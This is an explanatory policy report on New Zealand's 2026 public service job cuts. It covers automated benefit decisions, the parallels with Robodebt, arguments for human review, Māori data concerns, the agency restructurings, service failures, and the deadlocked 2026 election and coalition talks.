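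The shift in the burden of proof is a closer match. In both countries, the system acts against clients who don't respond. New Zealand's version is milder because clients usually have to confirm current facts rather than find old payslips, and because it suspends future payments rather than creating debts from past ones. But a suspension can do harm sooner, because a person can dispute a debt for months while still receiving an income.

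The change for children turning 18 is the nearest parallel. The ministry previously didn't require caregivers to confirm that a child was still dependent after that birthday. Now the system removes the child unless the caregiver confirms this. If an eligible family misses the message, the government saves money, so the ministry has a financial reason not to try hard to reach them.

Robodebt's pressure for savings could also recur in New Zealand. The Australian government had counted the scheme's savings in its budget before it knew whether the debts were real. New Zealand's ministry has to deliver the $158 million from automation and its $470 million share of the later baseline cuts. A manager who finds a fault in a system would have to report a budget shortfall along with the fault.

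The PSA union argued in *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026) that job cuts had left the ministry unable to monitor its automated decisions properly. The ministry's staff has grown recently, which weakens that claim, but the ministry is not exempt from the staff target, so it may have fewer people to check the system in future.

A reasonable rule can cause harm when there are too few staff. An automatic system may not be able to tell a client who never replied from one whose reply is waiting in a queue. The ministry already wrongly suspended some payments in 2026 because staff could not keep up with the paperwork from yearly reviews, according to News Wire's *Ministers told Parliament no benefits were cut* (2026).

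New Zealand was more open about the risks than Australia, since the ministry published the Privacy Commissioner's concern before the bill passed. But MPs had only a day to consider it, and the people most likely to spot practical problems, such as benefit advocates and caregivers, could not make submissions.

### Human judgement in decisions that affect rights

Sinclair also cites the Dutch child benefits scandal, which brought down a government, and the British Post Office's Horizon computer system. She argues that automation designed to save money can be a "false economy", because its failures are fast, large and expensive to put right. These cases show that such failures happen but not how often, because automated systems that work well rarely make the news.

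Her concern about skills applies to the new law. She describes "judgmental atrophy", in which people who rely on automated systems lose the ability to make difficult assessments. The ministry promises that a person will review any decision a client challenges. But if the system handles all the ordinary cases, fewer staff will get the practice they need to recognise an unusual one.

In the Maxim Institute's report, Henderson and Scrimgeour are much keener on AI and want the government to use it widely for handling documents, sorting applications and other administrative work. But in decisions that affect people's rights, they say AI should be "an augmentation to, rather than a replacement for, human judgement". They also want systems to pass a case to a person automatically when the case is unusual or the system's confidence is low.

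Henderson and Scrimgeour think strict limits on the riskiest uses of AI will let the government go further with other uses, since one scandal could stop progress for years. The PSA summed up the report's message as "slow down", which is only partly right because they say they don't aim to slow adoption for its own sake.

If the government applied their rule to every benefit decision, officials would waste time approving each routine renewal. Their suggestions for sorting applications are more practical, and include requiring human approval only for "adverse outcomes". A computer could then continue a payment by itself, but would need a person's approval to stop one.

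Having an official check each proposed suspension would probably be cheap. If the system proposed 50,000 suspensions a year and an official spent ten minutes on each, looking for an unread reply, an old address or a recent hospital stay, the checks would take about 8,300 hours, or the work of roughly five full-time employees. Even if the true figure were several times higher, the staffing cost would be small compared with the harm from wrongly stopping thousands of payments.

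Henderson and Scrimgeour admit that their approach may not work forever, because people may become unable to follow a machine's reasoning or improve on its judgement. At that point, a human check on a difficult medical assessment could make the decision worse. A human check would still be useful for simpler problems, such as a letter sent to the wrong house.

### Māori data and the Treaty of Waitangi

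The Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori chiefs and the British Crown, gives the government obligations to Māori. One objection to automated decisions is about who controls Māori data, which the PSA calls a *taonga*, or treasure. Sinclair opposes using this data to train general-purpose models overseas and doubts that such models suit an indigenous context.

This objection is strongest against language models from foreign suppliers. It is weaker against the ministry's current system, which applies fixed rules to records the ministry already holds and doesn't need a model trained on them.

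Another objection is that errors will fall more heavily on Māori, who are over-represented in the welfare system. This can happen even when a rule never mentions ethnicity. If Māori clients move house more often, for example, more of them will miss a letter and lose a payment. The ministry acknowledged that it had not done targeted consultation with Māori on the proposals. It expects its standard to catch unfair effects before a new process begins, but people who know why clients miss messages could have helped it decide what to check.

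Henderson and Scrimgeour propose a compulsory "Māori data audit". A system would need special oversight, including partnership with Māori, if it did any of the following:

- learned from Māori data
- inferred something about a person's Māori identity
- controlled access to resources in an area where Māori are disproportionately affected.

The benefits system would probably meet the last condition even though it uses only fixed rules. As a simpler first step, the ministry could publish suspension rates by ethnicity and the share of each group's suspensions that it later reverses. A much higher reversal rate for Māori would suggest that the system was wrongly stopping more of their payments.

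### Privacy law and the voluntary rules

The Privacy Act 2020 applies to automated decisions as it does to other uses of personal information. Agencies must take reasonable steps to check that information is accurate before they use it, and people can ask to see and correct what an agency holds about them. A scheme that treated average income as actual income would probably have difficulty meeting the accuracy requirement. But the Act gives people no general right to have a human make decisions about them.

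The Algorithm Charter, which the government launched in 2020, is a voluntary commitment by public agencies to explain how they use algorithms, manage bias and keep people involved. The Public Service AI Framework is also voluntary. According to Henderson and Scrimgeour, it recognises Māori data as a taonga and says the use of AI should be compatible with democracy and the rule of law. These principles are sensible, but an agency can fall short of them without breaking any law.

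The law requires the ministry to have a standard for automated decisions, so these decisions are under tighter rules than many other government uses of AI. Sinclair contrasts New Zealand with the European Union, where people can contest fully automated decisions in general, and with countries that require agencies to disclose their use of AI. Canada's public register lists more than 400 systems from 42 institutions, and Henderson and Scrimgeour recommend that New Zealand create one too. Because the public service has no AI strategy, a register would also help ministers see what departments are doing with AI.

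### Mistakes by human decision-makers

Case managers are often rushed, and two of them can reach different decisions on the same facts, but critics of automation sometimes compare it with an ideal official who has plenty of time and knows every rule. Delays also do harm, since someone who waits three weeks for a correct decision may be unable to pay rent in the meantime.

*When the Welfare System Gets It Wrong, an Apology Is Not Enough* (Hickey, 2026) criticises the ministry's growing use of automation, but also gives an example of human error. Over six years, staff recorded thousands of refused food grants with a code meaning that food was "not an essential need". The ministry said staff had used the wrong code and that the refusals were not necessarily wrong. Even so, anyone challenging a refusal would have been arguing against a false reason. A well-designed system could have rejected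 that code for a food grant the first time someone entered it.

Automated errors are also easier to trace. Once the ministry finds a faulty rule, it can search for everyone the rule affected and repay them. When hundreds of case managers each misunderstand a rule differently, the ministry may never find many of the mistakes.

The disadvantage is that automated errors happen together. Suppose staff get 3 per cent of 500,000 reviews wrong, which is 15,000 mistakes, and an automated system gets 1 per cent wrong, which is 5,000. The system is better on average. But if one faulty rule causes all 5,000 mistakes in the same week, the ministry needs enough people to answer the phones and restore the payments quickly. If it has used automation to justify cutting those people, the 5,000 mistakes may do more harm than the 15,000 would have.

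The ministry could run each new system alongside its staff for a few months before letting it stop any payments. Experienced case managers could then examine the cases where the system and staff disagreed to find out which was more accurate. The ministry could also use the results to estimate how many staff it needs to keep for the cases the system gets wrong.

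## Job cuts and service failures since the announcement

Six months after Willis's speech, very few people seem to have lost a job because of her plan. Its first budget cut, of 2 per cent, took effect only in July 2026, and agencies announced the largest restructurings since then as proposals, in October and November. By then critics were blaming "the cuts" for missed payments to pensioners, wrongly reduced benefits and the temporary closure of an earthquake monitoring centre.

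People use "cuts" to mean jobs that agencies abolished in 2024 and 2025, jobs lost to the May 2026 Budget, and proposals that a chief executive may still change. A service failure in October 2026 could easily result from jobs lost in 2024. It is less likely to result from a 2 per cent cut that was three months old, and it can't result from a restructuring that hasn't happened yet.

### From letters to proposals

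The government sent instructions to the whole core public service on 19 May, the day of the speech. The New Zealand Treasury lists 40 letters to chief executives and 30 to the ministers responsible for their agencies. The ministers for Corrections and Oranga Tamariki received letters even though those departments' budgets are protected, presumably because their staff count towards the target. On 29 May, the day after the Budget, the Treasury wrote to chief executives again about the "next steps for implementing FTE reductions".

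Chief executives seem to have had a lot of freedom over timing. In July the Public Service Commission said ministers had asked chief executives to work through what the reforms meant for their organisations "over time", alongside service priorities and digital change.

In October the Commission requested 15 per cent scenarios by mid-November, after the election. It said it was not asking for decisions yet, Tilo reported, and it declined to release its email to chief executives. The government therefore probably hadn't divided the 8,700 posts among departments by then. Agencies that had already announced restructurings were responding to their own budgets and problems, not carrying out shares of an agreed total.

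The Ministry of Justice has completed a smaller restructuring at the centre it hosts to coordinate the government's work on preventing family and sexual violence. On 10 June it began consulting staff on cutting 26 of the centre's 78 roles, according to the PSA. The final decision came on 27 August and took effect a month later. It abolished 35 roles, 11 of them vacant, and created 13, a net loss of 22, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Centre for Family Violence and Sexual Violence Prevention changes finalised* (2026).

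The Ministry of Justice is exempt from the new budget cuts, so they don't readily explain this cut, even though the ministry made it after May. The ministry said the new structure would "sharpen the Centre's focus" and didn't mention AI. The union said the centre was losing its coordinating role "for no apparent reason", while community organisations doing related work were losing government funding too.

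### A quarter of the roles at MCERT

The merger that created MCERT also predates the May plan. The government announced it in December 2025, according to LG Magazine's *One ministry to rule them all* (2025). In the decision recorded in the Public Service Commission's *Planning and infrastructure arrangements*, ministers noted that several agencies shared control over land use and infrastructure, and that having so many agencies made the public service harder to afford and change.

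MCERT opened on 1 July 2026. On 14 October it proposed cutting its roles from 1,675 to 1,275 by April 2027, with final decisions due in early December. Its chief executive, Jeremy Lightfoot, said the ministry had to save $50 million a year by 2028/29 and also manage cuts inherited from the agencies it replaced, according to News Wire's *MCERT super-ministry proposes 400 job cuts before election* (2026). At the average cost of a public service post, cutting 400 roles would save about $44 million of the $50 million.

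Lightfoot said the budget was the reason for the cuts and didn't describe AI as a reason for them or a way of making them. The ministry plans to organise itself into five groups, bring related work and shared services together, and have people work across teams.

Far fewer than 400 people would have to leave MCERT, because the ministry deliberately left 365 roles empty while it was being set up. It has about 1,310 people for 1,275 places, or 35 too many. By the union's count, the ministry would still abolish 1,187 of its 1,363 permanent roles and make staff apply for new ones, and they might not know the result until February 2027.

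MCERT is already working without those 365 people, so abolishing their roles shouldn't by itself make its services much worse. But it would make a temporary shortage permanent. The PSA said in a statement quoted by Tilo that the proposal would "bake in the severe understaffing".

The union also says the government has broken its assurance that the merger was not a cost-cutting exercise. Ministers may have given that impression in public, but affordability was already one of the factors in their 2025 decision.

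The PSA has a better argument in a line it quotes from MCERT's own proposal, that with fewer people the ministry can't "simply undertake the same volume of work in the same way". The union treats this as an admission that MCERT can't do its job, but it could also mean that the ministry will change how it works and get as much done. It would help to know which work, if any, MCERT intends to stop, because it is responsible for housing, transport and climate policy, where delays may not become obvious for years.

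### Why Inland Revenue could lose a fifth of its budget

*Jobs on the Line* (Tukaki, 2026) cites PSA figures that put Inland Revenue's baseline around 20 per cent lower by 2028/29, with hundreds of jobs at risk. The cuts that apply to most agencies total only 12 per cent, so something else must account for the other 8 percentage points.

Temporary funding is probably part of the explanation. Governments often give tax departments extra money for a few years to pursue unpaid tax, which is why Inland Revenue had been hiring. If its budget were $100 million and $8 million of that expired before 2028/29, general cuts of $12 million would leave it with $80 million, even though it faces the same percentage cuts as other agencies.

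Expiring funds or savings from earlier Budgets seem more likely to explain the 20 per cent figure, because the union describes a fall in the budget itself. Rising pay and prices could also bring the cut close to 20 per cent, but only in real terms.

The difference affects who is responsible for the job losses. If temporary funding ends on schedule, the jobs it paid for end because of a decision made before May 2026, although ministers could have renewed the funding.

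The PSA says Inland Revenue itself linked the expected job losses to its budget. AI isn't part of that explanation, either as a reason for the cuts or as a way to cover the lost work. It could become either later, since much tax work is comparing records, which computers do well.

The United States' tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service, lost nearly a third of its workforce in 2025 and then had to hire more than 2,000 people, according to *IRS needed to backfill thousands of jobs after cutbacks* (Cohn, 2026). New Zealand's cut is smaller and spread over several years, so Inland Revenue has a better chance of working out which staff it needs before they leave. If it gets this wrong, it will have to pay for redundancies and then for recruitment and training.

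### Cutting the agency that leads digital change

On 11 November, during the caretaker period after the election, the Public Service Commission proposed cutting the GDDA's permanent roles from 158 to 113 and its fixed-term roles from 14 to one. Because 24 of the permanent roles were vacant, 134 people would compete for the 113 places. The agency would advise other agencies instead of delivering digital services itself.

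The News Wire report says the unit that would close supports several public websites, including the government's main site, govt.nz, and the online marketplace where companies sign up to supply departments. Departments are supposed to use that marketplace to buy the shared systems the plan relies on. The union says the proposal doesn't make clear who would support the websites after the closure.

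News Wire had found no public response from the Commission to the union's criticism by 14 November. Roche came closest to an explanation in July, when he released the rapid review of digital delivery and said the GDDA had to be "fit for purpose" because it had "an integral role" in transforming the public service. According to the review, digital investment was fragmented and the GDDA had little influence over it. AI was not the reason for the proposed cuts, and nobody has suggested that AI would run the websites.

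The proposal could make sense because maintaining websites doesn't give the GDDA any control over the $13 billion that agencies planned to spend on technology. Collins had said more central investment and buying could cut that spending by up to 30 per cent, or $3.9 billion. A smaller agency that can stop departments from buying duplicate systems might save more than a larger one that spends much of its time running services.

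The GDDA will have fewer staff, and moving it from delivery to advice won't by itself give it more authority, because departments can ignore advice. The move will help only if ministers also use their power to veto technology spending that doesn't fit the plan.

Cutting the GDDA would also save little compared with what it could put at risk. At the average cost of a post, removing the 45 permanent roles would save about $5 million a year, or $25 million over five years. That is about 0.6 per cent of $3.9 billion, so losing even a small part of the savings on technology would cancel it out. In *PSC proposes slashing team responsible for public sector’s digital capability*, the Public Service Association calls the cut irresponsible while the government is driving digital transformation. The union represents the affected staff, but its argument has some merit.

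Officials expect to bring business cases for shared systems to the 2027 Budget, but the GDDA's new structure won't be in place until mid-April 2027. The staff who should be helping departments prepare those cases may be applying for their own jobs over the summer.

The Commission's corporate services team, which covers finance, communications, technology and governance, would gain a net 18 roles. The Commission may need them because it took over the digital agency from a much larger department in April. The increase is still awkward, because the plan is meant to shrink these functions.

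### Benefit errors at the Ministry of Social Development

The PSA blames two sets of errors at the Ministry of Social Development on the loss of hundreds of jobs there. 6,270 pensioners did not receive their winter energy payments, which help with heating costs, and the ministry wrongly cut the main or supplementary benefits of 14,450 people.

The May 2026 Budget is very unlikely to have caused the ministry's errors. The ministry does not face the 2 per cent cut, and its first 5 per cent cut doesn't start until July 2027. If a staff shortage caused the errors, it must have come from earlier job cuts or from moving people to other work. The ministry's total staff had grown by June 2026, but the teams that process payments could still have been short-staffed.

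The winter energy payment, which the ministry normally pays automatically, is worth about $20 a week to a single pensioner, or roughly $450 over a full winter. The 6,270 people who missed it are about 0.7 per cent of those on the state pension, which looks more like a fault affecting a particular group of records than a general shortage of staff. A staff shortage usually delays payments that need manual work, whereas a faulty software rule leaves out everyone who fits it.

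Staffing could still have contributed. If some pensioners' records need a manual step before the automatic payment can start, a backlog would affect only those pensioners. A ministry with fewer technology staff may also test its software less thoroughly or take longer to notice that people are missing.

Staff shortages are a more plausible cause of the wrongly cut benefits. An earlier News Wire report said the ministry had wrongly suspended some payments in 2026 because staff couldn't keep up with the paperwork from yearly reviews. Some of the 14,450 people may have had their payments suspended for this reason.

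In that kind of case, the mistakes would have been prevented by either enough staff to read the forms or software that checked for unread forms before stopping a payment. Hiring more staff might fix the problem this year, but the next surge in paperwork could bring it back unless the ministry also fixes the software.

Ministers can also create a staff shortage without cutting jobs if they add work. The PSA says tougher benefit sanctions have put clients under more pressure and left staff rushing from one client to the next. If reviews and disputes grew by 10 per cent while the workforce grew by 3 per cent, the ministry could fall behind despite having more staff.

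### Two closures of the earthquake monitoring centre

The PSA said on 15 October that staff shortages after "brutal funding cuts" had twice shut down the country's round-the-clock geological hazard monitoring centre in the previous few days. New Zealand has about 20,000 earthquakes a year, most of them too small to feel. Instruments can keep recording when the centre is unstaffed, but people still have to judge whether a distant earthquake might cause a tsunami.

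The centre belongs to Earth Sciences New Zealand, which is a state-owned research organisation, not a department. Its staff don't count towards the 55,000, so the staff target can't have caused the closures directly. Any cuts to its funding large enough to cause a shortage by October were probably decided well before the May announcement.

A small shortage could close a centre like this. There are 8,760 hours in a year, and a full-time employee works about 1,750 of them after holidays and sick leave, so keeping one seat filled all the time takes about five people. If one resigns and another falls ill, the other three can cover the gap with extra shifts, but only for a while, and someone without the right training can't take over.

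The union says the centre closed because funding cuts left it without enough staff. The roster would show whether it closed because nobody was available to work. It is harder to show that funding cuts caused the shortage, because the centre could have had the money for another analyst but failed to find one, or several people could have been sick in the same week.

### How to tell whether a cut caused a failure

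Blaming a service failure on job cuts requires evidence that the team responsible lost staff before the failure, and that those staff would have done the work that went wrong. A department's total headcount is a poor measure of this. At the Ministry of Social Development, the useful data would be the number of people processing reviews each month, the number of unread forms, and the dates of the mistaken suspensions. If the errors rose soon after the backlog did, the union's case would be much stronger.

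How often the same failure happened before also matters, because a ministry that deals with around a million pensioners makes mistakes every year. If 6,000 of them missed the payment in an ordinary winter, 6,270 would be bad but would not be evidence that recent cuts were to blame. If the usual number was 200, something must have changed, and investigators would have to compare changes in staffing with changes in software and policy.

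In August the PSA said the ministry had already cut security guard numbers at 20 regional service centres and was proposing to cut them from three to two at another 22. The ministry's data showed fewer security incidents in 2026. The union replied that staff under-report violence because they are too busy or don't think a report will change anything.

Both could be right about the data, since recorded incidents can fall while violence rises. But the ministry cut guard numbers in stages, so it could compare the first 20 offices to lose a guard with the next 22 before they lost one too. The comparison could use police call-outs and injury claims, which depend less on whether a busy employee fills in a form. Even a good comparison would reveal little about the risk of a very rare attack, such as the 2014 shooting that killed two staff at the ministry's Ashburton office.

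The PSA wants a law requiring public agencies to carry out a "public good test" before any major restructuring, assessing its effects, including those on services, staff capability and safety. The union has an interest in slowing restructurings, and the test would delay sensible ones too. But agencies would have to record how well a service was working before they changed it, which would make it much easier to settle later arguments about whether the change caused any problems.

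### Redundancies, vacancies and hiring so far

In the year to June 2026, the latest full year with figures, 597 people were made redundant. The plan was announced only six weeks before that year ended, so nearly all of those redundancies must have come from earlier decisions. The restructurings since then give a rough idea of how many people might have to leave.

| Restructuring | Net roles removed | Vacant roles | Staff without a place |
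|---|---|---|---|
| MCERT (proposed in October) | 400 | 365 | 35 |
| GDDA, permanent roles (proposed in November) | 45 | 24 | 21 |
| Family and sexual violence centre (decided in August) | 22 | 11 | 11 |
| Total | 467 | 400 | 67 |

The last column shows the smallest number of people who would have to leave if nobody resigned first. Actual redundancies could be higher, because some existing staff won't suit the new roles and managers may hire other people instead.

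These figures support Willis's claim that much of the reduction could come from not replacing people who leave. Vacancies make up 86 per cent of the net reduction in the table, compared with at most 42 per cent at one large agency in the 2024 round. That agency proposed cutting 755 full-time-equivalent posts, and 316 of the roles it planned to abolish were vacant, according to the Public Service Commission's *REPORT Agency Change Activity as at 20 June 2024* (2024). The agency had grown from 2,632 staff in 2017 to 4,509 at the end of 2023, so it probably had more room for cuts than most.

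The 55,000 target counts employees, not roles. If all three restructurings go ahead, they will remove 467 roles but reduce the number of permanent and fixed-term staff by only about 80, including the GDDA's fixed-term posts. That is less than 1 per cent of the reduction still needed in June.

AI has played little part in these decisions. The clearest exception is the Department of Conservation's technology restructuring, which the PSA attributed to both AI and cost-cutting. The other agencies have mostly cited budgets or a change of focus.

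Wellington is likely to lose the most jobs in the later cuts. The capital has 41.2 per cent of public servants and would lose about 3,700 jobs if the cuts were proportional across regions, according to Commission figures that Tilo reported. Its share could be higher because ministers want the savings to come from head-office work.

When the first 5 per cent budget cut starts in July 2027, ministries that have already given up their vacant roles will have to make staff redundant, find savings elsewhere or stop some of their work.

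## The 2026 election and the standing of the target

By 5 December 2026, four weeks after the election, New Zealand still had no new government to decide whether the larger budget cuts would go ahead in July 2027. The coalition that set the target of 55,000 staff had fallen one seat short of a majority and needed the support of a small centrist party, Opportunity.

### How binding the target is

Ministers described the target in two slightly different ways. In their joint statement for the National Party, Willis and Goldsmith wrote of "about 55,000 public servants". In the speech that Moir reported, Willis said "no more than 55,000", which sounds like a cap.

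Neither version is law. Cabinet agreed to the programme, so a later Cabinet can change the number or drop it without going to Parliament. Labour's Cabinet removed the previous staff cap in May 2018, about seven months after taking office.

A chief executive would still be unwise to ignore the target, because Roche, the Public Service Commissioner, reviews chief executives' performance and supports the cuts. But the target matters only as long as ministers and the commissioner keep asking about it.

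The budget cuts are harder to drop. The New Zealand Treasury's *Fiscal Strategy* (2026) describes the "sinking lid" on operating budgets as the government's way of carrying out the overhaul. The Budget already includes the lower amounts, so restoring the money would count as new spending. But Parliament votes most departmental funding one year at a time, and so far it has voted only the 2026/27 money. A new government could restore funding for later years in the 2027 Budget, before the first 5 per cent cut takes effect.

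The table shows what that would cost, using the Treasury's savings figures.

| What a new government drops | 2027/28 | 2028/29 | 2029/30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The staff target only | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Both 5% cuts | $393m | $786m | $786m | $1,965m |
| Both 5% cuts and the 2% cut | $499m | $892m | $892m | $2,283m |

Dropping only the staff target would not reduce the planned savings, which come from percentage cuts to departments' budgets. Because most departments would still have 12 per cent less money, the change would mainly affect those that keep their full budgets, such as Corrections, which would be freer to hire.

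Restoring the money will look more expensive in the next Budget. If the 2027 Budget covers the four years to 2030/31, it will include a third year of the full $786 million. Cancelling both 5 per cent cuts will then cost about $2.75 billion, or an average of $688 million a year. That is more than a quarter of the $2.4 billion a year the government allowed for net new spending in 2026.

### What the parties said before the vote

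National went into the election with the plan as its policy. ACT had welcomed it in May and asked for deeper cuts. New Zealand First was part of the coalition whose Cabinet approved the plan, although the party's leader, Peters, had resisted the cuts to his own ministry, Foreign Affairs.

Labour opposed the plan from the start but took longer to say what it would do instead. When it released its fiscal strategy on 23 August, it called strong public services "an investment in New Zealand's future". The PSA (2026) responded the same day by asking for "a clear commitment" to reverse the cuts.

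Labour was more specific in October, after the new ministry MCERT proposed cutting 400 roles. Camilla Belich, its public services spokesperson, told RNZ that Labour would stop the restructuring and "wouldn't be implementing the cuts that the National party announced in their upcoming budgets", News Wire reported. "Upcoming budgets" probably refers to the two 5 per cent cuts. Her statement doesn't clearly cover the 2 per cent cut that had already started, or specify how many public servants Labour would employ.

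On 15 October, at the PSA's Wellington office, the Greens promised to reverse the 8,700 job cuts. Few of those jobs had gone by then, so a reversal would mostly have meant cancelling future cuts. Tamatha Paul, the Green MP for Wellington Central, said the capital couldn't withstand more cuts, either financially or in morale.

Opportunity's priorities were elsewhere. News Wire's *Final New Zealand election count leaves the coalition one seat short* (2026) lists five bottom lines that the party set during the campaign:

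- stronger powers to promote competition
- limits on lobbying and political donations
- a ten-year health plan agreed across parties
- an end to bottom trawling
- keeping New Zealand's international climate commitments and its Climate Change Commission.

None of these sets a size for the public service, but the climate commitments could affect its size indirectly. MCERT is responsible for much of the government's climate work, so Opportunity has reason to ask whether the ministry can still do that work with a quarter fewer roles.

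### The union's poll on replacing staff with AI

A poll by the research company Talbot Mills, published on 25 June, found that 53 per cent of New Zealanders rejected the plan to use AI to replace the work of some public servants. The PSA commissioned the poll and released the result on the day it launched a campaign to change the government.

The union's announcement doesn't quote the question or give the sample size. People might answer a question about "axing 9,000 workers" very differently from one about using AI to reduce paperwork. If Talbot Mills surveyed about 1,000 people, a common size for a national poll, the margin of error would be about three percentage points, so the true figure could be from 50 to 56 per cent.

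The PSA also said the poll showed that most people don't believe AI can replace public servants. The 53 per cent figure doesn't show that, since someone could think AI can do the work and still not want the government to replace staff with it. The poll is reasonable evidence that the idea was unpopular, but it gives little indication of whether people objected to the AI, the job losses or both.

### The 15 per cent scenarios

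The Public Service Commission said it requested the 15 per cent scenarios in October so that whichever party won the election could see the options and their consequences if it decided to keep the target. A spokesperson for Goldsmith said he knew of the request and that the incoming government would make the decisions, according to Tilo.

Tilo described the mid-November deadline as weeks before polling day, but it fell about a week after the vote on 7 November.

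If every department cut 15 per cent, the June workforce of 63,912 would fall to about 54,300, nearly 700 below the target. The Commission may have wanted room for growth, or it may have rounded up from 14 per cent.

Requesting plans for one side's policy during a campaign could make officials look partisan. But the target was the sitting government's policy, and a new finance minister would have only a few months to prepare a Budget. The scenarios could help even a government that opposes the cuts, because chief executives would have to say which services they expected to lose.

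### The election result

The three coalition parties had a two-seat majority on election night. Reuters' *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026) and other outlets reported that National lost two seats in the final count on 27 November, which added special votes, including those from overseas.

| Party | Seats | Share of party vote |
|---|---|---|
| National | 40 | 28.35% |
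| ACT | 13 | 10.54% |
| New Zealand First | 12 | 9.60% |
| Opportunity | 7 | 6.06% |
| Labour | 36 | 29.88% |
| Greens | 17 | 14.06% |
| Te Pāti Māori | 5 | 0.63% |

National, ACT and New Zealand First have 65 of the 130 seats, and Labour, the Greens, Te Pāti Māori and Opportunity have the other 65. Neither group has the 66 needed for a majority. Labour won more votes than National but fewer seats, because National won more local electorates than its share of the party vote entitled it to and keeps the extra seats.

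It is hard to tell from the result whether voters supported the job cuts. The three parties that approved the plan won 48.5 per cent of the party vote, and the two that promised to stop it won 43.9 per cent, but many of those voters presumably cared more about other issues.

### Restructuring under a caretaker government

After an election, the existing government stays in office as a caretaker until a new one takes over. Under a convention in the Cabinet Manual, the government's guide to its own procedures, it continues routine business but puts off significant decisions while it is unclear who will govern. If a decision can't wait, ministers should look for a temporary arrangement or, if there isn't one, consult other parties to make sure most of Parliament would support the decision.

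The convention is aimed mainly at ministers and is not a law. Chief executives employ the staff and usually make the decisions about restructuring. A chief executive can probably consult staff on a proposal during this period, as the Public Service Commission began doing with its digital agency in November. Carrying out a large restructuring is harder to justify if the next government might want to stop it.

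MCERT had planned to make its final decisions in early December. Belich had asked the government to "show restraint" and leave significant workforce decisions to its successor. Consultation closed four days before the election, and the ministry probably expected to know by December who would be in charge.

MCERT could respect the convention by keeping its vacant roles empty and postponing its other changes. A new government could fill those roles. Making most staff compete for new jobs would be much harder to undo, because some of the best people may leave. But waiting would leave staff uncertain about their jobs for longer, and the ministry would still have to find its savings.

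The caretaker period doesn't suspend the 2 per cent cut, which is already part of this year's budgets.

### The coalition talks

Luxon repeatedly ruled out working with Opportunity during the campaign but changed his position after the vote. He said on 27 November that formal negotiations would take "as long as it takes", according to Xinhua's *New Zealand PM says coalition negotiations could take time after election deadlock* (2026). Two days later he met Opportunity's leader, Qiulae Wong, for talks that his office called constructive.

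According to Mills (2026), in *Coalition talks*, staff from the four parties had started talking by 5 December, but most of the leaders had not met formally. The 2023 talks, among three parties, ended three weeks after the final result. Oliver (2026), in *Kingmaker or spoiler?*, thought a government was unlikely before the new year. The new Parliament must meet by 14 January. If the parties can't agree, New Zealand may have to vote again.

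*Untangling the spider's web of coalition negotiations* (Chapman, 2026) describes each party's position on 1 December. The public disputes it covers include whether Peters can be foreign minister and the future of the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the Crown, but not the staff target. Chapman also noted that Luxon was negotiating without Willis or Chris Bishop, the minister responsible for MCERT, although both had been on his team in 2023.

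If the coalition reaches a deal with Opportunity, the target will probably survive in some form, since National and ACT both want a smaller public service and Opportunity has not made dropping the target a bottom line. But Opportunity will have influence over the cuts even if they don't come up in the talks. The 2027 Budget will contain the first 5 per cent cut, and the government will need Opportunity's seven MPs to support that Budget or at least abstain.

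Seymour has called Opportunity's members "thoughtful and evidence-based people", according to interest.co.nz's *National leader Christopher Luxon says formal negotiations will begin, could be challenging* (2026). If he is right, they may ask for the detailed modelling of AI savings that the advice to ministers largely lacked.

Delaying the second 5 per cent cut by a year would be a fairly cheap compromise. It would cost a one-off $393 million and give departments longer to get new systems working before they lost the staff. The government could also move the staff target to 2031, the date officials suggested in April.

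The delay in forming a government is already a problem for departments. MCERT allowed about six months between proposing its new structure and having people in their new jobs. A department that waited until a government took office in February to start a similar process would finish around August, after the first 5 per cent cut had begun. It could start earlier, but then it might put its staff through a restructuring that the next government doesn't want.
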